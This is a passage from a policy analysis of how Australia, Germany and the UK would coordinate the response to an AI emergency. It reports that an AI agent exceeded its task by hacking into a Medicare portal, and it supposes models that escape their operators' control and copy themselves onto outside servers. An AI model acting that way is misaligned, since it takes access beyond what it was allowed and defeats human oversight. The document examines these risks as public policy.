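Infrastructure failure has no separate category. The energy minister would lead on a blackout and the transport minister on a major rail stoppage, but water, telephone and payment failures fall into a category only if they count as cyber incidents. If one AI fault cut the power, stopped the trains and closed hospitals, at least three ministers would have a claim to lead. PM&C would then work with NEMA and the other agencies to choose a coordinating agency, and NEMA would coordinate until they agreed.

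If officials treated the event as an unlisted hazard, NEMA would also begin as the coordinating agency, with the emergency management minister in the lead. The wording of the table's last category fits AI slightly awkwardly, because it covers hazards that nobody has anticipated and that no existing plan can deal with, and the government has plainly anticipated AI incidents. But another rule in the framework gives NEMA the role by default whenever a crisis is novel or "not designated", and PM&C could apply that rule to a runaway model without arguing about whether anyone had foreseen it.

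Large-scale deception that caused no security incident could also fall under the default rule, since the definition of a crisis includes harm to public trust in government. A financial crash set off by AI might fall outside the framework, because in the 2024 edition PM&C excluded crises that governments manage mainly through policy, including financial and economic ones.

How a crisis is classified matters less as the harm grows. The framework has four tiers of coordination. At Tier 4, which covers extreme to catastrophic crises, NEMA coordinates the response to any hazard, and the prime minister becomes the lead minister but can delegate the role. At Tier 3, NEMA can take over if the designated agency shows that it cannot cope, and PM&C can start the handover itself. The first agency then continues to manage the effects in its own sector. If an AI emergency first looked like a minor software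 fault, the main danger would be a delay in telling the people who can raise the tier.

### An early test in 2026

Such a delay occurred in September 2026, during an incident that did little damage, as far as is known. On 19 June an internal OpenAI agent, which staff had asked to research medical spending, hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages tabled in parliament to trace what followed. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach internally by 12 August. On 10 September it wrote to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff noticed the email the next day and confirmed the weakness on 15 September.

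The National Cyber Security Coordinator, whom the framework names to lead on cyber incidents, learned of the incident nine days after OpenAI sent the email, as did the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records. It later apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) for the unauthorised access and its handling of the response.

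The government ordered an inquiry within days. PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found that the Commonwealth had well-designed and tested procedures for malicious cyber activity, but they were not designed to identify and respond to novel incidents like this one. Officials were unsure how new the incident was, so they did not consider its wider implications early. The reviewers wanted technical agencies to share information with the National Cyber Security Coordinator faster, and the government to consider requiring AI developers to report safety incidents by a fixed deadline.

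The episode is good evidence of how warnings move within the Commonwealth government, but much weaker evidence of how they move between the Commonwealth and the states. The breach involved a Commonwealth system, and PM&C's *Terms of Reference* named only Commonwealth bodies as partners in the review. If the agent had entered a state hospital's system instead, the warning would also have had to pass from one government to another.

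### What the auditors found

Before the Medicare breach, the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) had examined whether the framework was fit for future crises. The auditors studied seven versions from 2020 to 2023 and the review that led to the 2024 rewrite. They concluded that the new framework was "largely appropriate" and had made roles clearer. They assessed the framework's design but did not examine how it had worked during COVID-19 or any other crisis, or whether agencies had followed their national plans.

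Several of their findings are relevant to a hazard as new as AI. Between 2020 and 2023, PM&C's updates mostly recorded changes that had already happened, and it did not consult the states on three of them. NEMA's two annual national exercises had focused mainly on natural disasters, although since 2022 they had included complications such as mass power cuts. By July 2024, 32% of the publicly available national plans had gone at least three years without an update. The Commonwealth had also created a reserve of public servants to help in a crisis. Its members had general skills, but the 2023 review had identified a shortage of people qualified for crisis management roles.

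ANAO made five recommendations, four to PM&C and one to NEMA, and both agencies agreed:

- PM&C should document a consistent process for annual updates and record significant issues for later, fuller reviews.
- It should give agencies stronger guidance on writing and updating their crisis plans, and formally answer an earlier recommendation from a parliamentary committee.
- It should make planning for future scenarios a regular part of reviewing the framework.
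- It should set criteria for publishing plans, so that others involved in a crisis know the arrangements.
- NEMA should document how it uses official advice on gaps in exercises, and its yearly analysis of the hazard list, to choose what to exercise, covering all hazards as well as natural ones.

The third and fifth could help most with AI, because they would have officials rehearse for a kind of crisis that has not happened yet. Publishing more plans would help state officials, who need to know what the Commonwealth expects of them.

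### Should Australia have an AI crisis plan?

In its National AI Plan of December 2025, the government chose to handle AI incidents through the existing framework. Two months later, *China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too* (2026) argued that this was not enough. The article, published on the Australian Strategic Policy Institute think tank's commentary site, The Strategist, proposes adding AI to the hazard list and writing a national plan for it. It cites China, which included AI security alongside earthquakes and cyberattacks in its national emergency plan in February 2025.

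The article's main argument is that officials would otherwise treat AI incidents as cyber incidents and bring in the wrong people. If an AI system coached someone in making a biological weapon, nobody would have breached the confidentiality, integrity or availability of any system. The same could be true of a model that escaped its operator's control and copied itself, depending on how it did so. A model that broke into other people's computers would cause an ordinary cyber incident, as the OpenAI agent did, but one that copied itself onto servers it had paid for might not.

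The proposed plan would set out possible responses, such as restricting access to a model, rolling back a service or isolating affected systems, and who could authorise each one. It would also introduce AI developers, data centre operators and safety experts, many of whom have never dealt with Australia's emergency managers, to the National Coordination Mechanism before a crisis. Since the model and its developer could well be overseas, the plan would include working contacts abroad, especially in the United States. NEMA would test the arrangements in its exercises.

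The case for relying on the existing framework is that governments cannot write a plan for every possible cause. Many of the effects would be familiar, and the energy and health departments already have plans for their own sectors. The default rule ensures that someone coordinates from the start, and the lead can change as the facts emerge. A separate AI plan could add confusion if officials first had to decide whether AI was the cause. PM&C's rapid review gives this view some support, since it says AI is likely to affect many kinds of hazard and calls for the agencies responsible for each to reassess their plans.

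But the default rule names a coordinator without requiring much preparation. The duty to maintain a national plan and train staff for it applies to the listed hazards, and the national plan entry for novel hazards is "N/A". Past additions to the list also support adding AI. The government added cyber incidents in 2023 after a review of earlier crises found that roles were unclear, and it added space weather because of the risk to critical infrastructure. A senior officials' committee reviews the list every year, so adding AI would not require a new law.

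A short AI plan alongside the existing ones would meet most of the objections. It could leave blackouts to the energy department and cover what that department cannot do, such as finding out what a model is doing and reaching the people able to stop it. Without regular exercises, it could become as neglected as the plans that ANAO found out of date. Any power to compel a company would still have to come from legislation.

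The Strategist's proposal also leaves out the states. Its plan would involve companies and experts, but state officials would have to decide which hospitals could keep working if the Commonwealth asked a developer to switch off a model the hospitals relied on. State officials would need to help write the plan, and they would need a way to contact NEMA when a local fault might be national.

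## In Germany, is an AI emergency a disaster for the Länder or a matter of civil defence for the federation?

Unless Germany is at war or close to it, an AI emergency there is a disaster for the Länder to handle. Germany has no separate legal regime for AI emergencies, so officials would have to work with the existing division of powers in the constitution, the Basic Law. It leaves peacetime disasters to the 16 Länder (disaster protection, or Katastrophenschutz) and makes the federation responsible for protecting civilians against the dangers of war (civil defence, or Zivilschutz). If an AI-driven attack shuts down a hospital's computers, the effects on the ward are the same whether or not it is an act of war, and investigators may need weeks to find out who did it. A German district, like an Australian premier, can declare a disaster without first settling what caused it, but the federation's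 powers depend on the kind of danger.

### Where the Basic Law draws the line

Articles 30 and 70 of the Basic Law leave to the Länder every task and field of legislation that the Basic Law does not give to the federation. Neither article mentions disasters, which belong to the Länder because no other article assigns them to the federation. Article 73 gives the federation the exclusive right to legislate on defence, including the protection of the civilian population. German officials often speak of Bevölkerungsschutz, or population protection, which covers both disasters and civil defence and can make the federation's peacetime role sound larger than it is.

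Disaster response and civil defence rely on the same people. Under the federal civil protection act, the Länder's disaster units would also protect civilians in a war, acting on the federation's behalf. The federation buys them extra vehicles and equipment for this, which they may also use in peacetime floods and fires. The federation also runs the Technisches Hilfswerk (THW), a mostly volunteer agency with pumps, generators and engineers. A volunteer might bring a generator to a hospital in either a disaster or a war, but the orders and the money would come from different places.

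### How a district declares a disaster

Each Land has its own disaster law. In Bavaria, an event is a disaster if it endangers, to an unusual extent, many people's lives or health, the natural environment or valuable property, and if agencies can overcome it only by working together under one authority. That authority is normally the district or the city, whose officials formally declare when the disaster begins and ends. The regional administration and the Land's interior ministry rank above them and can lead if the disaster spreads.

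Once a disaster exists, the authority directs the fire brigades, aid organisations and other agencies involved. It can also clear an area and require private individuals and companies to provide labour, vehicles or premises. A disaster can have a digital cause. Anhalt-Bitterfeld, a district in Saxony-Anhalt, declared one in 2021 after a cyberattack on its offices. The same damage from a faulty AI model would also have justified declaring a disaster.

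The disaster definitions in Bavaria and Saxony-Anhalt are stricter about harm than about causes. Saxony-Anhalt's also covers threats to vital supplies, which Bavaria's does not list, so if card payments failed for two days, a Bavarian district would have to show that the failure endangered lives or property. A model that had escaped its developer's control but had not yet hurt anyone would probably not count as a disaster in either Land.

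### What Article 35 lets the federation do

Federal help normally starts with a request, as it does in Canada and Australia. The Basic Law allows more as the danger grows.

| Provision | Situation | Who starts it | What the federation can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 35(1) | Any official task | The authority that needs help | Lend staff, equipment and expertise |
| Article 35(2) | Natural disaster or particularly serious accident; serious threat to public order | The Land | Send Federal Police and, in a disaster or accident, soldiers and other agencies' staff |
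| Article 35(3) | Natural disaster or accident that endangers more than one Land | The federal government | Tell Länder to lend each other police; deploy Federal Police and soldiers to support the police |
| Article 91 | Imminent danger to the existence or free democratic order of the federation or a Land | The Land, or the federal government if the Land cannot or will not act | Take command of Land police; instruct Land governments if the danger crosses their borders |
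| State of tension (Article 80a) | Not defined, but short of an armed attack | The Bundestag, by two-thirds of votes cast | Use emergency laws that otherwise lie dormant |
| State of defence (Article 115a) | Armed attack on Germany, or an imminent one | The Bundestag, by two-thirds, with the Bundesrat's consent | Instruct Land governments and, if urgent, their agencies |

The Bundestag is the federal parliament, and the Bundesrat is the chamber in which the Land governments vote on federal laws.

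Either a malfunctioning model or an attacker could cause an "accident" under Article 35. In 2006, in a case about shooting down hijacked aircraft, the Federal Constitutional Court accepted that a particularly serious accident can be caused deliberately. A German cabinet would therefore avoid the argument over the word "accident" that could delay a Canadian cabinet. In 2012 the court added that soldiers may use military force at home only in exceptional situations of catastrophic proportions. It also held that, when more than one Land is in danger, the whole federal cabinet must decide to deploy them, even in urgent cases. Soldiers who only help to rebuild a hospital's servers don't need a cabinet decision, because Article 35(1) covers ordinary technical help.

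Article 35(3) gives the federal government only a narrow power to instruct the Länder. It can tell Saxony to lend police officers to Brandenburg, but it cannot take over Saxony's disaster staff or decide which hospital Saxony reopens first. A region whose software has failed also needs other help more than it needs police. The Bundesrat can demand an end to the measures at any time. If the affected Länder ask, the federation can coordinate help from elsewhere, but under the civil protection act the Länder still run the response.

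### If the state itself is in danger

Article 91 lets the federation override a Land that refuses to act, even in peacetime. It requires a danger to the existence of the state or its democratic order, so a threat to many lives is not enough. No federal government has ever taken command of a Land's police under it. An AI-driven attack that disabled police communications and several Land governments at once might qualify. Large-scale deception during an election might too, if it made a lawful transfer of power impossible, but ministers would have trouble proving that in time. Even then, the article mainly lets the federation deploy police and instruct Land governments, and it contains no special powers over software companies. Article 37 also lets the federal government, with the Bundesrat's consent, compel a Land to meet its duties to the federation, but a Land would probably not breach those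 duties merely by handling a disaster differently from how the federal government wanted.

The Basic Law does not define a state of tension, so whether one exists is a political judgement. Declaring one would activate laws that let the government direct transport, production and labour. The Bundestag can also approve the use of particular emergency laws without declaring a state of tension. Neither step alone would place the Land governments under federal command. A state of defence would, and it would also let the federation legislate in fields that normally belong to the Länder. Germany has never declared a state of tension or a state of defence.

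Few cyberattacks would justify a state of defence. *Verfassungsrechtlicher Rahmen staatlicher Cyberabwehr* (2026), a paper on the constitutional limits of cyber defence by the Bundestag's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), quotes the legal scholar Barczak on the related question of when a state may use force in self-defence. Barczak argues that a cyberattack must match a conventional armed attack in scale and effect. It would have to cause considerable injury and damage and destroy critical infrastructure, and Barczak thinks that even advanced and sustained cyberattacks would normally fall short. Barczak was writing about international law, but the Basic Law also requires an attack "by armed force", so German lawyers would probably reason similarly. An attack that switched off the power for a week without breaking anything would be a difficult case, as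 it would be under Canada's "serious violence" test.

### One attack with several legal labels

Suppose an AI-driven attack locks the patient records of hospitals in Saxony and Brandenburg, and nobody knows whether the cause is an intruder or a bad update. Districts in both Länder declare disasters, move patients and ask their interior ministries for help. They can legally do this without knowing the cause. Because the danger covers two Länder, the federal cabinet could already use Article 35(3) if the harm is serious enough.

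By the afternoon a ransom note has appeared, so the event is now also a crime, and Land police and prosecutors investigate. The Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) helps to coordinate them, but its constitutional power to avert danger on its own covers only international terrorism. Even then, it can use that power only when the danger crosses Land borders, when it is unclear which Land's police are responsible, or when a Land asks it to take over. The second condition would fit an attack with no clear location, but the BKA could not use the power against a gang that only wants money, because such a gang is not a terrorist group.

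On Tuesday the same malware stops trains. Rail security is a task of the Federal Police, so a second federal force has a claim to act. If the malware also reaches a federal ministry, the federal cyber agency must defend that ministry's network. A week later, intelligence analysts suspect a foreign state. The districts' disasters and the police investigation continue, while the federal government considers a diplomatic response and perhaps a state of tension. The Bundestag and Bundesrat could move the attack into civil defence proper only if its effects were comparable to those of an armed attack.

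A new label seldom replaces an earlier one, and the hospital still needs its records back whichever applies. Late attribution therefore matters much less for the districts than for the people trying to stop the attack at its source, whose powers depend on who is behind it and which systems it threatens. The research service notes that attackers can hide behind other people's hijacked computers or lay false trails. Even tracing the right machine may not show who was using it or on whose behalf. The domestic intelligence service covers threats inside Germany and the foreign service covers those abroad, so uncertainty about an attack's origin can also make it unclear which service is responsible.

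If there is no attacker, most of the federal categories would not apply, because a model malfunction is neither terrorism nor war, and perhaps not a crime. The Länder would then be managing an emergency whose cause they could not easily investigate, let alone stop, with federal technical advice and whatever help the developer offered.

### Who brings the information together

The Federal Office of Civil Protection and Disaster Assistance (BBK) is the closest German counterpart to Australia's NEMA. It plans for civil defence, trains local crisis managers and runs the national warning system and its phone app, NINA. Officials could use the system and app to send real evacuation orders and contradict fake ones. The BBK does not command the Länder's disaster units, and a proposal to make it a central office for both the federation and the Länder has not changed that.

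The BBK also hosts the joint federal–Länder situation centre (GMLZ) in Bonn. Its staff work around the clock, collecting reports from the Länder and federal agencies, preparing an overview and finding scarce equipment when a Land asks for it. Like the staff of NEMA's situation room, they can spot a failure common to several regions only if the regions report it.

The software side of the same event would go to another agency, the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI). The BSI protects federal networks, receives incident reports from operators of critical infrastructure and can send teams to help restore important systems. It has its own IT situation centre, which might be studying a suspicious update while the other centre was counting closed hospitals, so the response would depend heavily on how quickly their staff shared information. The BSI, BBK, police, intelligence services and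 armed forces exchange information in the National Cyber Response Centre, but it too has no command over the Länder.

The Länder usually reach political agreement through the interior ministers' conference. The 16 Land ministers decide unanimously, the federal minister attends without a vote, and the decisions are not legally binding. The conference is useful for setting common standards before an emergency, but it can be slow. A working group of federal and Land officials first met in November 2024 to plan public shelters. In July 2026 officials were still agreeing the details of the resulting concept with the Länder, according to the federal government's answers to a parliamentary question, *Umsetzung, Finanzierung und Bundeszuständigkeit des Pakts für den Bevölkerungsschutz* (2026). In the first hours of an AI emergency, ministers would have to rely on phone calls and arrangements made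 earlier.

### Who may act against the attacker's systems

Active cyber defence means acting on the systems behind an attack, such as by diverting their traffic or deleting malware from a server abroad. In June 2026 the federal government (Bundesregierung) proposed giving its agencies new powers of this kind in a bill to strengthen cybersecurity, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung der Cybersicherheit* (2026). The government argued that large attacks easily cross the boundaries between Länder and between agencies, and that protecting one's own systems is no longer enough.

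Two weeks later the research service considered which level of government may do this under the Basic Law. Averting danger is in principle a task for the Länder, and the service thought this probably holds for civilian cyberattacks too. The federation may act only where a particular article gives it a role. Some lawyers have suggested that the federation also has an unwritten power over cyberattacks because of their nature. Most of the lawyers the service cites reject this idea, because such a power covers only matters that a single national rule can regulate.

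The analysis then takes the federal agencies one by one:

- The BKA might receive active powers against "cyberterrorism" that crosses Land borders. For lesser attacks the terrorism article would not support them, and the service left open whether the federation's power over foreign affairs could.
- The Federal Police might be able to defend border, rail and air traffic systems. Treating cyberspace as a border would go too far, since it would turn a special force into a general one.
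- The BSI can take defensive measures, but active countermeasures appear to exceed the federation's powers.
- The intelligence services currently only gather and assess information. The Constitutional Court has not settled whether the Basic Law would let them do more.

The armed forces are a separate case. German officials distinguish civilian cyber defence, aimed mainly at criminals and other private attackers, from military cyber defence, aimed at states. The research service acknowledges that many legal questions about who may conduct active cyber defence remain open. An agency that does not yet know who is attacking also cannot be sure which rules apply.

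The research service did not examine whether the bill was constitutional. Its analysis nevertheless raises doubts about the BKA's role, because the bill gives that office the new task of averting danger from attacks on IT security. The Federal Police provisions fit the analysis better, since they apply only to tasks that force already has. The police union GdP (2026) considered the bill's constitutional basis defensible, but pointed out that general protection against cyber dangers stays with the Länder, so an attack on several of them could still lead to disputes over who is responsible. Herpig, a cybersecurity expert at the think tank interface, criticised the draft for greatly expanding intrusive powers while leaving responsibilities fragmented.

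The Länder raised little objection on this point. In July the Bundesrat asked for lighter burdens on companies and for a court order whenever the BKA interferes with private or commercial systems, but it did not dispute the federation's right to legislate. The Bundesregierung (2026) refused most of the requests and argued that the special protection for private devices does not extend to non-private systems.

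The Bundestag adopted the bill on 12 November with the votes of the governing CDU/CSU and SPD, the news agency dpa reported in *Germany reinforces cyber-attack defence* (2026). The Bundesrat approved it on 20 November, according to dpa-AFX's *Bundesrat stimmt neuen Befugnissen zur Cyberabwehr zu* (2026). A German law then needs the federal president's signature and publication to take effect. The Constitutional Court could still strike out part of the law despite the Bundesrat's approval, because the Länder cannot give the federation a power that the Basic Law withholds.

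### What the new powers could do in an AI emergency

*Aktive Cyberabwehr* (Schebitz, 2026) reports that a junior interior minister defended the law partly by saying that AI makes weaknesses faster to find and easier to attack. It also mentions recent attacks on supermarket freezers in Germany and other European countries, which forced shops to throw away tonnes of thawed food. An attack like that does too little damage in most districts to count as a disaster, but it is too widespread for any one Land's police to stop.

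The June bill would let the Federal Police ban the operation of a dangerous system, divert or block its traffic, and read, change or delete data on it without the owner's knowledge. Hacking into private devices to collect data requires an urgent danger to something important, such as essential public bodies or many people's computers, and normally a court order. If there is no time to get one, senior police officials can issue the order themselves, which is quick enough to be useful in an AI emergency, but it lapses after three days unless a court confirms it.

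The Federal Police must also pass what they learn to the armed forces if there are signs that the attack concerns defence. This is sensible when attribution is late, because the armed forces could see the evidence before a foreign state's involvement was proven. But the rule only moves information between federal bodies, so the districts dealing with the closed hospitals would still depend on the ordinary channels for information.

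The powers fit less well when an AI system causes harm that no one intended. The Federal Police's powers cover attacks that involve certain criminal offences, such as spying on data or computer sabotage, which generally require intent. The OpenAI agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal in June 2026 would be a hard case, because its operators had asked it only to research medical spending. Lawyers could argue that the harmful act is enough to justify preventive police work, even if no one could be convicted. A court might disagree, so an official who had to decide within an hour would not have a clear answer.

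The federal agencies will also need time to build the capacity to use the new law. The government estimated that the BKA would need 264 more staff for it, the Federal Police 90 and the BSI 21, with the Federal Police adding its posts gradually between 2027 and 2031.

### The dispute over critical infrastructure

Another law, the KRITIS-Dachgesetz (critical infrastructure umbrella act), requires operators of critical facilities to assess their risks, plan for failures and report serious incidents. It took effect in March 2026 after an argument with the Länder about how large a facility must be to count as critical.

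The federal government wanted the duties to apply, as a rule, to facilities that supply at least 500,000 people. The Länder wanted a threshold of 150,000 because their districts have to cope when a smaller waterworks or power network fails. The final law kept the higher figure but gave the Länder some room to add facilities. A high threshold spares small operators paperwork and lets federal officials concentrate on the failures that would hurt the most people.

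That reasoning works better for storms than for shared software. If ten waterworks that each supply 100,000 people use the same AI control system, one fault could cut off a million people, even though none of the ten would reach even the threshold the Länder had asked for. A rule that also took account of shared suppliers would cover this risk. Lowering the threshold alone would not cover it, but would give the authorities contacts and plans at more of the places where an AI emergency might first appear.

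### The 2026 pact for civil protection

The federal cabinet agreed on a broader programme, a "pact for civil protection", on 20 May 2026. *Eckpunkte Pakt für den Bevölkerungsschutz* (Bundesministerium des Innern, 2026) sets out the pact's key points and promises €10 billion of investment by 2029. The interior ministry's main concern is Russia, and its plans range from protective suits to new buildings for the THW. None of the plans is specific to AI, but several would help with the consequences of an AI emergency.

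The most useful measure may be a shared digital overview of crises inside Germany, which the federation is to develop with the Länder. The ministry says it wants to overcome obstacles that arise because different levels of government and departments share responsibility. If the overview includes hospital and network failures as well as floods, officials could notice much sooner when failures share a cause. The ministry also wants to be able to trigger sirens centrally through the warning system by 2027 and is setting up a steering staff for civil defence.

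In July, the federal government confirmed in reply to members of the opposition AfD that the €10 billion was already in the 2026 budget and the medium-term financial plan. The Länder and municipalities cannot apply for a share, because federal agencies will spend most of it themselves, but the government calculated that €5.8 billion would wholly or mainly benefit them. That figure includes spending on the digital radio network, which mostly serves Land and local responders, and on vehicles that their crews use.

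Much remains to be done on emergency power. The government plans to spend €61.5 million by 2029 on a national reserve for blackouts. Yet about 30% of the THW's own sites have no independent emergency power, according to earlier government figures cited by the AfD members, and in July the government had not finished its plan for equipping them. In a blackout caused by AI, some THW units would need generators for their own bases before they could take any to hospitals. A former head of the BBK has put the total need for civil defence at around €30 billion. When the Greens asked about the gap, the government replied in *Zeitenwende in der Zivilen Verteidigung* (Bundesregierung, 2026) that it would first turn the €10 billion into real capabilities, after which the Bundestag could consider more.

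The pact's most important promise for an AI emergency is a set of rules for crises short of a state of tension or defence. The interior ministry intends to draft these rules to give the federation, Länder and municipalities clear guidance and let them prepare in advance. An attack whose author is unknown is one such crisis. The Greens complained that responsibilities in crises affecting several Länder are mostly unclear and that officials have not practised the procedures. The government hopes to bring the necessary bills to cabinet by 2027, together with changes to the civil protection act and the dormant supply laws.

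The federal government also told the Greens that it is not considering amending the Basic Law for this purpose. The new rules could therefore require federal agencies to share information sooner and set out how they and the Länder will work together while the cause of a crisis is still unknown. But they could not let a federal minister take command of a Land's disaster response in peacetime, even if the same software failed in all 16 Länder.

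## In the United Kingdom, what could Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland decide for themselves?

In an AI emergency, the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland would run their own hospitals and much of the local response, but they could not stop the UK government from overriding them. Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets UK ministers make temporary laws on almost any subject, including devolved ones. German federal ministers have no such power over the states in peacetime. No UK government has ever used Part 2. If it were not used, what each devolved government could decide would depend on which service had failed, because the three do not all control the same services.

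### Which matters are devolved

The Westminster Parliament keeps reserved matters and has handed over devolved matters to Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. England has no devolved government, so UK ministers run English services directly. The table simplifies how powers are divided in the fields most relevant to an AI emergency.

| Field | Scotland | Wales | Northern Ireland |
|---|---|---|---|
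| Hospitals and ambulances | Devolved | Devolved | Devolved |
| Police | Devolved | Reserved | Devolved |
| Electricity supply | Reserved | Reserved | Devolved, except nuclear energy |
| Telecommunications | Reserved | Reserved | Reserved |
| Financial services | Reserved | Reserved | Reserved |
| National security | Reserved | Reserved | Reserved |

*The Amber Book*, the UK government's crisis manual, does not include AI in its list of devolved and reserved matters for Northern Ireland. Responsibility would therefore depend on what the AI had damaged. If software that reads medical scans started giving wrong results in Glasgow, Cardiff, Belfast and Liverpool, four separate health services would have to decide whether to stop using it. An instruction from the health secretary in London would bind only the English service. If investigators then traced the fault to a foreign intelligence service,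 the UK government would take charge of the security response, but the devolved governments would still be responsible for patient care.

Wales would have the least control in some emergencies. If an AI-driven attack caused a blackout and then public disorder, the Welsh Government would be responsible for neither the electricity supply nor the police. Northern Ireland's ministers would be responsible for both, and Scotland's only for the police.

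Westminster can legislate on devolved matters. By convention it does not normally do so without the devolved parliament's consent, but the courts do not enforce that convention.

### The duties of local responders

Part 1 of the act covers preparation for emergencies. Emergency services, councils and health bodies are "Category 1" responders, which must assess risks, write emergency plans, prepare to keep their own services running and warn the public. Utilities and transport companies are among the "Category 2" responders, which only have to cooperate and share information. Neither category includes AI developers or cloud providers, so a council planning for an AI emergency has no right under the act to information from the company whose software it uses.

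Many government functions under Part 1 are devolved. Scotland has its own regulations for responders, while Welsh responders follow the same regulations as English ones. In Northern Ireland the duties apply to fewer bodies, and departments mostly work from a civil contingencies framework maintained by the devolved government, the Northern Ireland Executive.

Responders meet in 38 local resilience forums in England and four in Wales. The forums are not legal entities and cannot give their members orders. The Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Post-Implementation Review 2027* (2026), a call for views on the act, acknowledges that the government designed the forums mainly for short, local incidents, and that many risks now last longer and cross boundaries. It adds that no consistent level of organisation exists between the forums and central government. If shared software failed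 in ten forum areas, each forum could manage the effects in its own area, but officials higher up would have to notice that the failures were connected.

### Emergency regulations under Part 2

Part 2 allows emergency regulations without a separate emergency declaration, and the regulations take effect before Parliament has examined them. The King normally makes them by order on ministers' advice, but a senior minister can make them if waiting for the order would cause a serious delay. The devolved governments cannot make them, and none of the three has a general emergency power like that of a Canadian province or an Australian state.

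With a few exceptions, the regulations can do anything an Act of Parliament could. They could order hospitals in Scotland to share staff with hospitals in England, for example, or give Scottish ministers extra powers to run the response themselves. They cannot introduce conscription, ban strikes or impose prison sentences of more than three months.

The regulations must meet three conditions, known as the "triple lock":

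- An emergency has happened, is happening or is about to happen.
- The measures are necessary and urgent to prevent, control or reduce some aspect or effect of it.
- The regulations are appropriate and proportionate.

Ministers must lay the regulations before Parliament as soon as possible, and Parliament must return if it is in recess. The regulations lapse after seven days unless both the House of Commons and the House of Lords approve them. Even if approved, they expire 30 days after ministers made them. Ministers can then make new regulations for another 30 days, but these also need approval within seven days. Parliament can amend or reject the regulations each time. The Scottish Parliament, the Welsh Senedd and the Northern Ireland Assembly have no vote.

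Before making regulations that apply in Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland, UK ministers must consult the government there, unless a senior minister decides that the matter is too urgent. In a dangerous malfunction, British ministers could therefore act much faster than a Canadian cabinet, which would have to consult the provinces first. Under the act, a failure to consult does not make the regulations invalid, but someone affected by them could still ask a court to quash them for failing the triple lock.

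The regulations must also provide for an emergency coordinator in each devolved nation where they have effect, and a similar coordinator in each affected English region. A UK minister appoints the coordinators and can give them directions. They help organisations work together under the regulations but do not command the devolved governments. Officials would decide the name and membership of any committee supporting an English coordinator at the time, so in the first days of an AI emergency they would be setting up part of the structure while using it.

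### Would the three types of AI emergency qualify?

An AI-driven cyberattack that closed hospitals across Wales would fit the act easily. An emergency includes any event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare, and disruption of health services is one of the listed forms of damage. The others are:

- loss of life, illness or injury, and homelessness;
- damage to property;
- disruption of supplies of money, food, water, energy or fuel;
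- disruption of communications or transport.

British ministers would not have to show that the attack had physically broken anything, so they would avoid the Canadian argument over whether disabling a system counts as "serious violence". They would not have to identify the attacker either. An attack that had already closed hospitals would qualify under the act without relying on its separate heading for war and terrorism that threaten the country's security.

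A malfunction that did the same harm would also qualify, because the act does not limit the causes of damage to human welfare. A model that had escaped its developer's control but had not yet hurt anyone would be a harder case. Ministers could argue that an emergency was about to happen, since the definition covers events that "may cause" loss of life. They would need evidence that the danger was serious and imminent, and the developer might hold most of that evidence.

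Large-scale deception counts as an emergency under the act only when it endangers people or disrupts one of the listed systems. Fake evacuation orders that sent drivers towards a fire could qualify, and so might AI-generated emergency calls that blocked the lines. A campaign of fake videos that damaged trust in an election would not, because the act does not list harm to democracy or public trust. If a foreign state ran the campaign, ministers could use the security heading only if it amounted to war or terrorism. The theft of millions of patient records would not qualify either, as long as hospitals kept working and nobody was hurt.

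Part 2 also requires a larger-scale threat, one to the UK, a devolved nation or an English region. Part 1 covers a threat to a single place, so one hospital's failure can trigger local responders' duties.

### Why governments have left Part 2 unused

The Cabinet Office describes Part 2 as a last resort and advises planners not to assume that ministers will use it. Governments usually rely on laws for particular sectors, such as those on interruptions to energy or water supplies. Parliament has already checked that those powers are proportionate to the problem, and the companies and officials who must follow them know what they contain. Ministers also used other legislation instead of Part 2 to respond to the pandemic in 2020.

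The procedure also favours existing law, because *The Amber Book* tells the lead department to establish first that no other power will do the job. The department then gets its minister's agreement, drafts the regulations and chairs a working group that includes officials from the devolved governments. Government lawyers review the text and the central crisis committee approves it. Officials who had rehearsed these steps might complete them in a day, but nobody has ever carried them out in a real emergency.

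Preferring sector laws makes sense when a crisis stays within one sector, as an attack on a water company mostly does. If an AI model ran out of control, lawyers would have to search laws on telecommunications, health, energy and computer crime for powers that might apply, some held by UK ministers and others by devolved ministers. Part 2 would be most useful in that situation because one set of regulations could cover all of those fields across the UK, although a crisis like that would also be the hardest time to use it well for the first time.

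### Who would lead in London?

The UK government assigns each serious risk to a lead government department, its version of a lead agency. That department plans for the risk, leads the national response and oversees recovery, with support from other departments. The reasoning is that officials who deal with a sector every day have the expertise and contacts. Each devolved government leads on devolved matters in its own territory.

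No statute requires any of this. A UK department that failed to plan for emergencies would answer only to Parliament, through its minister, whereas a council that failed to plan would be breaking the law. The Cabinet Office considers the model effective because it gives responsibility to the people who have the knowledge. It is also easy to change when a new risk appears. But a risk nobody has assigned may go without a plan for years, and no one will have broken a duty.

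Departments' responsibilities can change quickly, as they did for AI. Until July 2026, most AI policy belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which Prime Minister Andy Burnham abolished in his first week in office. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), AI strategy and the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, moved to the Cabinet Office. Telecommunications, online safety and the handling of false information went to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS). The business department took over support for emerging industries.

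In *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (2026), the journalist James Ball considered AI policy the most fragmented part of the reorganisation and doubted how much of it the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, would oversee from day to day. His concern is also reasonable for an emergency, when specialists in the Cabinet Office would understand the AI model but DCMS would deal with the telephone companies and any flood of fake videos.

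The Cabinet Office is now responsible for the largest share of AI policy, but it did not name a lead department for an AI emergency in its July announcement, nor did Narayan in the October statement to Parliament. The public list of leads, which accompanies the Cabinet Office's *UK National Leadership for Risk Identification, Emergency Preparedness, Response and Recovery* (2011), dates from August 2023, before the reorganisation. Officials updated the web page on 26 November 2026, but only to remove some older guidance.

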